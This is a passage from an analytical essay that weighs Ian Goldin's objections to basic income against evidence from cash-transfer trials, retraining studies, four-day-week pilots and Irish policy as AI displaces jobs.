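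To show that cash causes the damage, Goldin would have to compare places that lost the same number of jobs but received different amounts of money. He did not do that. On the podcast he described the worst-hit communities as places "where people aren't supported", which suggests that poverty is part of the problem.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of having a job from those of having money. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the refugees have no legal right to work. For eight weeks, one group received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) just for answering a short survey. Another group earned the same amount on average by working three days a week, for about two and a half hours a day, walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. A control group received 50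 taka a week.

The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three other measures into an index of well-being. Work raised it by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Depression was ten percentage points less common among the workers than in the control group. At the end, about 70% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. More than half chose unpaid work over 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings when the study began.

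This strongly supports Goldin's view that a job is worth more than its wage. It also helps show which of the benefits he listed mattered in the camps. Workers came to see themselves as more valuable to their families, which is close to what he meant by status. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that friendships or social contact explained the improvement, and giving workers a calendar of their working days made no difference. Men seem to have gained the most. Men who received only cash ranked themselves lower within their families than men in the control group, while women ranked themselves higher with either work or cash.

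The researchers warned against applying the results too widely. They had designed a light, useful job with a low-stress employer, and they offered it to people who had almost nothing else to do and often asked for work. Many real jobs are worse. Also, an American who works an hour and a half less each week chooses to, whereas the law kept the refugees from working. A displaced worker who wants a job and can't find one is in a situation much closer to theirs.

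Even in the camps, cash did not make people worse off overall. Life satisfaction rose in both the cash group and the work group. The experiment is therefore evidence that cash is a poor substitute for work, which is a weaker claim than Goldin's.

The longer trials do not show widespread harm from the payments either:

- **Finland:** Recipients reported less mental strain and more satisfaction with life. But nobody had surveyed them at the start, so the difference may not be due to the basic income, as the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results* explained.
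- **Texas and Illinois:** Well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the control group's level. Marriage and divorce did not change significantly. More recipients reported a disability, perhaps because they saw doctors more often.
- **Germany:** Mental health and life satisfaction improved significantly, according to Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*.
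- **Kenya:** Depression fell and people saw fewer of their neighbours drinking every day, although recipients of the 12-year payments also felt less in control of their lives.

These are averages over groups in which many people kept working. A few people could have stopped working and become miserable without changing the averages much, so the trials can't rule out that such people suffered the harm Goldin described.

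### When jobs disappear

None of these trials took place while machines were eliminating jobs on a large scale. The American payments began during the pandemic, but most of the data come from 2022 and 2023, when people were going back to work. The Kenyan trial during the pandemic comes closest to a test in a severe downturn. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* that recipients suffered somewhat less from hunger, sickness and depression than people in other villages, but lost the extra income their new businesses had brought in.

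Goldin's worry about incentives matters less when jobs are scarce. If ten people want the same job and one of them stops looking, somebody else takes it and total employment stays the same. In Kenya, even before the pandemic, workers from outside the villages seem to have taken over the paid farm work that recipients had given up.

The loss of meaning and status would be a larger problem in such an economy, because more people would be out of work against their will. But withholding a basic income would not give them their jobs back. It would leave them with less money, and the camp experiment gives no reason to think that this would be better for them.

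One way to save the argument is to stop machines from taking the jobs. The Financial Times column *UBI fans must remember a job is about more than the money* argues that people who want a job should be able to have one, even if that somewhat lowers productivity. The columnist goes further than Goldin and would "switch off the machine" if AI and plentiful employment turned out to be incompatible.

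## What did Goldin want instead, and would it help displaced workers?

Goldin's fifth reason for rejecting basic income is that it lets leaders postpone a discussion about the future of jobs. His own proposals, in The Irish Times version of the essay, are brief. In one sentence, he calls for more part-time work, shorter working weeks, and rewards for work at home, creative industries and care. Earlier in the essay, he calls for stronger safety nets that help people find work, retrain or move to another city.

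He did not estimate what any of this would cost or explain how a government would get employers to shorten the working week. He held basic income to a much higher standard. The essay mentions health and education only as budgets that a basic income might take money from, so it doesn't propose better public services, though Goldin did so later.

Retraining people and helping them move will only work if there are vacancies somewhere. Shorter working weeks and payments for care could help even if there aren't enough jobs, so they better suit the future Goldin predicted.

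### What he said during the pandemic

In March 2020 Goldin began asking governments for something he called a basic income. In The New York Times' *Just How Bad Could a Coronavirus Recession Get?* (2020), he asked the US government to help employers guarantee one to gig workers and hourly contractors, who he said numbered 57 million. Two weeks later he went further, writing with Muggah in *The world after coronavirus cannot be the same* that basic income guarantees had seemed utopian a month earlier and now belonged "at the centre of every government's agenda".

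They wanted the money to go to "all in need", so it was not a universal payment, although this looks like a change of mind. *Viral Inequality*, their other article that month, published by Project Syndicate, is more ambiguous. It lists "universal minimum income policies" among the ways to reduce inequality, alongside higher minimum wages, stronger collective bargaining and taxable child benefits. A minimum income policy usually tops up incomes that fall below a set level, which is the kind of safety net Goldin had called vital in 2018.

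By November 2020 he was clearly against universal payments again. He told The Irish Times that giving money to the wealthy was a waste and that he preferred safety nets and higher wages for low-paid workers. He also said that paying everyone half the Irish minimum wage would cost more than the country's welfare budget. He was right about the gross cost. The minimum wage was then €10.10 an hour, so half the pay for a 39-hour week was about €197. Paying that to five million people would cost about €51 billion a year, well over the welfare budget. The same article gives the cost of paying every resident as €6.5 billion, but that can't be a gross figure because it is only about €25 a week each.

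Goldin complained that unemployed people would get "less than they need". But €197 was only €6 below Ireland's standard jobseeker's payment, so his complaint applies to the existing benefit as well.

The pandemic changed Goldin's view of public spending more than his view of basic income. His 2021 book *Rescue* argues for a more active state, and he told Morris, in *Interview with Ian Goldin*, that the pandemic had "rendered redundant" the old argument that governments couldn't afford to spend more. At the book's launch, recorded by the University of Oxford, he said a massive debt could lead either to a crisis or to higher growth, depending on how the money was spent. He favoured spending it on education, health and clean energy.

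This weakens his 2018 warning about deficits, though he could still object that a basic income is not an investment. He also said governments could carry so much debt only if interest rates stayed very low, and central banks began raising them sharply the following year.

Goldin gave public services a much larger place in his later work. In Gavi's May 2021 article *COVID-19*, he argued that spending on health, education, housing and benefits, funded by taxes on the wealthy, can greatly reduce inequality. His best example was Ireland, which would be the most unequal of the 34 richest countries without taxes and public spending, but is more equal than the UK with them. Standard income statistics include cash benefits but not free schooling or hospital care, so the comparison mostly shows how much taxes and cash benefits can reduce inequality.

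*Rescue* also proposes ways to raise the money. The South African sociologist Webster, in *Book calls for a rethink of capitalism amid the ravages of Covid-19*, lists wealth taxes on the top 1%, higher inheritance taxes, steeper income taxes and an end to tax havens. He thought the proposals sensible but complained that Goldin paid too little attention to economic power. This matters for displaced workers because employers have little reason to share the gains from automation with people they no longer need. The higher wages Goldin recommended in 2020 would also do nothing for someone without a job, and they would give employers slightly more reason to replace workers with machines.

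### What would people retrain for?

If Goldin was right that jobs are disappearing faster than new ones appear, retraining mostly affects who gets the new jobs. For example, if machines eliminate 100 jobs while 70 new ones appear, retraining that filled all 70 would still leave 30 people without work.

He may have been wrong about the jobs, in which case retraining deserves more credit. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a New York Fed study by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), examined 1.6 million spells of training in American federal programmes between 2012 and 2023. It compared trainees' earnings with those of similar people who had only received help looking for a job. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations, but by 25% less than it did for workers from less exposed ones. Those who trained for another AI-exposed occupation gained 29% less than those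 who chose more general training.

These are fairly encouraging numbers for people who had mostly been on low incomes. But the comparison was not randomised, and people who sign up for a course may be more determined than people who don't. The data also end in 2023, before AI could do much of the work it does now. The gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff and workers probably had less need to retrain.

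Randomised trials have found larger gains from programmes that train people for a specific industry. One such programme, WorkAdvance, ran in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma. Its providers screened applicants, taught them skills that local employers wanted, and kept helping them after they found work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed WorkAdvance and similar programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%. Graduates earned more mainly because they got into better-paid occupations, which is what a displaced worker needs.

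The screening limits how far a government could expand this training. The providers looked for people who were likely to finish the course and suit the employers, while a national scheme would have to take everyone who had lost their job. Someone also has to guess which industry will be hiring. One WorkAdvance provider trained people for IT support, a sensible choice in the early 2010s but a riskier one now.

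Help with moving has a similar problem. If the booming cities don't build more homes, part of a subsidy for newcomers will go to landlords. Much of the marketing, design and technology work that AI now seems to be squeezing is also in those cities.

If there are too few vacancies, a government that wants everyone in work has to create jobs. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects basic income for much the same reasons as Goldin, but it calls for policies that steer AI towards improving jobs and create new ones if AI eliminates millions. Goldin's essay has no equivalent proposal.

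### Sharing out the work

Goldin's best answer to the shortage of jobs is to divide the remaining work among more people. A firm with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week has 4,000 hours of work. If new software reduces that to 3,200 hours, the firm can dismiss 20 people or keep all 100 on a 32-hour week.

The difficulty with cutting working hours by a fifth is pay. If the hourly wage stays the same, workers lose a fifth of their income. If weekly pay stays the same, each hour of work costs the firm 25% more, which gives it another reason to automate.

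The largest trial of a four-day week avoided this problem by getting people to do the same work in less time. *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, which covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including the UK, the US and Ireland. The organisations first reorganised their work to make it more efficient, then shortened the week for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell, while job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved. Staff at 12 comparison companies showed no such pattern.

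The organisations had volunteered, and employees who want to keep a free day have a reason to answer a survey favourably. Even so, the trial is decent evidence that a shorter week is good for people who have jobs. A shorter week offers much less to people without jobs. If 100 employees do five days' work in four, their employer can afford to keep paying them in full but has no leftover work for new hires.

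Work sharing that saves jobs needs either lower pay or a subsidy. Governments tried subsidies on a huge scale in 2020, when Germany and the UK covered part of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. According to STIAS's *Urgent need for more social cohesion and better-regulated globalisation* (2020), Goldin warned that saving companies was "postponing the pain" and could prop up failing firms. He asked whether governments should support people directly instead. His concern was reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with wanting people to keep their jobs, because a subsidy for shorter hours has to go through an employer.

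### Paying for care, study and art

Goldin also wanted society to reward the unpaid work people already do. This fits his prediction well, since children and elderly parents will need care however many jobs machines take.

Paying people for unpaid care could be expensive. About five million people in England and Wales provide it, according to the 2021 census. Paying each of them £5,000 a year would cost £25 billion, not counting parents who stay at home with young children. A government could hardly pay a displaced accountant to look after her father and refuse a neighbour who had been doing the same for years. The cost therefore depends on how many people provide care, and most of the money would go to people unaffected by automation.

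The economist Anthony Atkinson had proposed a broader version in the 1990s, called a participation income. It resembles a basic income, but recipients have to contribute to society. Paid work, caring for others, studying, training, looking for a job and approved voluntary work all count. Pensioners and people too ill or disabled to work also qualify.

A participation income meets Goldin's objection that basic income rewards people for staying at home. The experiment in the Rohingya camps gives it some support, because paid work improved well-being much more than cash alone. But the refugees had a new job to do, while most people on a participation income would carry on as before. It does not meet his objection about cost, because almost everyone would qualify. It would therefore cost nearly as much as a basic income of the same size, and officials would also have to check whether people were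 really volunteering. Unless the checks were strict, the scheme would in effect be a basic income with added paperwork, but strict checks would mean that some people who look after relatives lose their money because they can't prove it.

Daniel Susskind, another Oxford economist, shares Goldin's pessimism about jobs and proposes something similar. According to strategy+business' *A brave new workless world*, he would make a universal payment conditional on contributing to society, and suggests art, politics, education, housework and care as possible contributions. He admits he finds it hard to say exactly what should count.

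Korinek and Juelfs doubt that governments should keep encouraging work forever if machines make labour redundant. They accept that policy should encourage work if it creates social connections or political stability, or if people underestimate what it does for them, but they suspect that in the long run society would do better to find other ways of providing these benefits. Goldin wrote as though only work could provide them, but his wish to reward care and creative work is already a step towards their view.

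Ireland has tried something close to what Goldin meant by rewarding the creative industries. Charmaine Cozier's *Why is basic income being debated?* (2026) reports that the government now has a permanent scheme for 2,000 artists, after a pilot of more than three years. The pilot paid €325 a week to recipients chosen by lottery from the eligible applicants. Despite its name, Basic Income for the Arts is a targeted benefit, because only artists can apply.

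The government's cost-benefit analysis found that the pilot returned €1.39 for every €1 it cost, but most of that return was a money value placed on the artists' improved well-being, not ordinary profit. The scheme is also tiny, costing about €34 million a year at the pilot's rate and reaching roughly one Irish resident in 2,500. It may keep some artists working who would otherwise have given up, but it does nothing for laid-off workers who aren't artists.

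### Basic income as one part of a package

Supporters of basic income often want the same things as Goldin. The American campaigner Scott Santens wrote *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI* in reply to a newspaper columnist, but much of it also applies to Goldin's alternatives. Santens describes basic income as a floor that people build on with wages. He wants it alongside universal healthcare, shorter weeks without loss of pay, stronger collective bargaining and, if necessary, public jobs. He expects AI to disrupt between 10% and 25% of jobs, not to end work altogether.

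Santens also points out that wage subsidies do nothing for people who care for relatives or volunteer, while a basic income pays them automatically. This is simpler than registering and inspecting unpaid work. But a basic income pays the same amount to people who do no such work, so it supports carers without giving them the recognition that Goldin had in mind.

His claim that basic income would create jobs is less certain. He argues that people with money to spend keep firms from cutting staff, so net job losses would be larger without a basic income. That is plausible in a slump, especially if the government borrows the money. If it raises taxes instead, the people who pay them will spend less. Total spending then grows only to the extent that recipients spend a larger share of their income than taxpayers do, and firms may use some of the extra revenue to buy software instead of hiring.

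A country can have both a basic income and retraining schemes, so Goldin was wrong to present them as rivals in principle, but they do compete for money. In the November 2020 article in The Irish Times, Laura Bambrick of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions said the cost of an adequate basic income would be better spent on reforming benefits and improving public services. Santens puts the net cost of an American basic income at the poverty line at about 2% of GDP, but that estimate relies on the same 50% tax on recipients' earnings as the British one. A government that has already imposed such a tax will find it harder to raise more for the rest of Goldin's list.

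### Has basic income delayed the debate?

Goldin's fifth reason is a prediction about how leaders behave, and some have behaved much as he feared. White noted in October 2025 that AI leaders whose products threaten millions of jobs were among the strongest advocates of basic income, a payment that governments would have to fund. *Why UBI is not the answer to the impact of AI*, an article featured by the Basic Income Earth Network, disputes the two claims behind their case, that AI will devastate the labour market and that the extra productivity will let governments hand out money without causing inflation. It argues that the second wouldn't follow even if the first were true. The network exists to promote discussion of basic income, so its decision to feature this criticism is some evidence that the idea isn't shutting debate down.

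Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, is a better test because he is in government. In January 2026 he suggested that a basic income might be needed to manage the disruption from AI. Fortune (2026) reported his remarks in the same week that Amazon confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts. Stockwood mentioned basic income together with a lifelong system for retraining, one of Goldin's own remedies, rather than as a substitute for reforming work.

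His remarks also started an argument about jobs. The Financial Times columnist who would rather switch off the machine responded to them by defending subsidies for hiring young people and for adapting workplaces to disabled employees. Similarly, Goldin wrote down his ideas on part-time work and care in his essay because he wanted to refute basic income.

This doesn't prove that governments would have done more or less if nobody had proposed a basic income. Retraining schemes and shorter working weeks have their own opponents, and ministers can postpone them even without a debate about basic income. In Ireland, politicians mostly postponed basic income itself. The coalition that took office in 2020 promised a trial within five years, and the Department of Social Protection said the Low Pay Commission would examine the idea "in due course". By 2026 the country had a permanent payment for 2,000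 artists.
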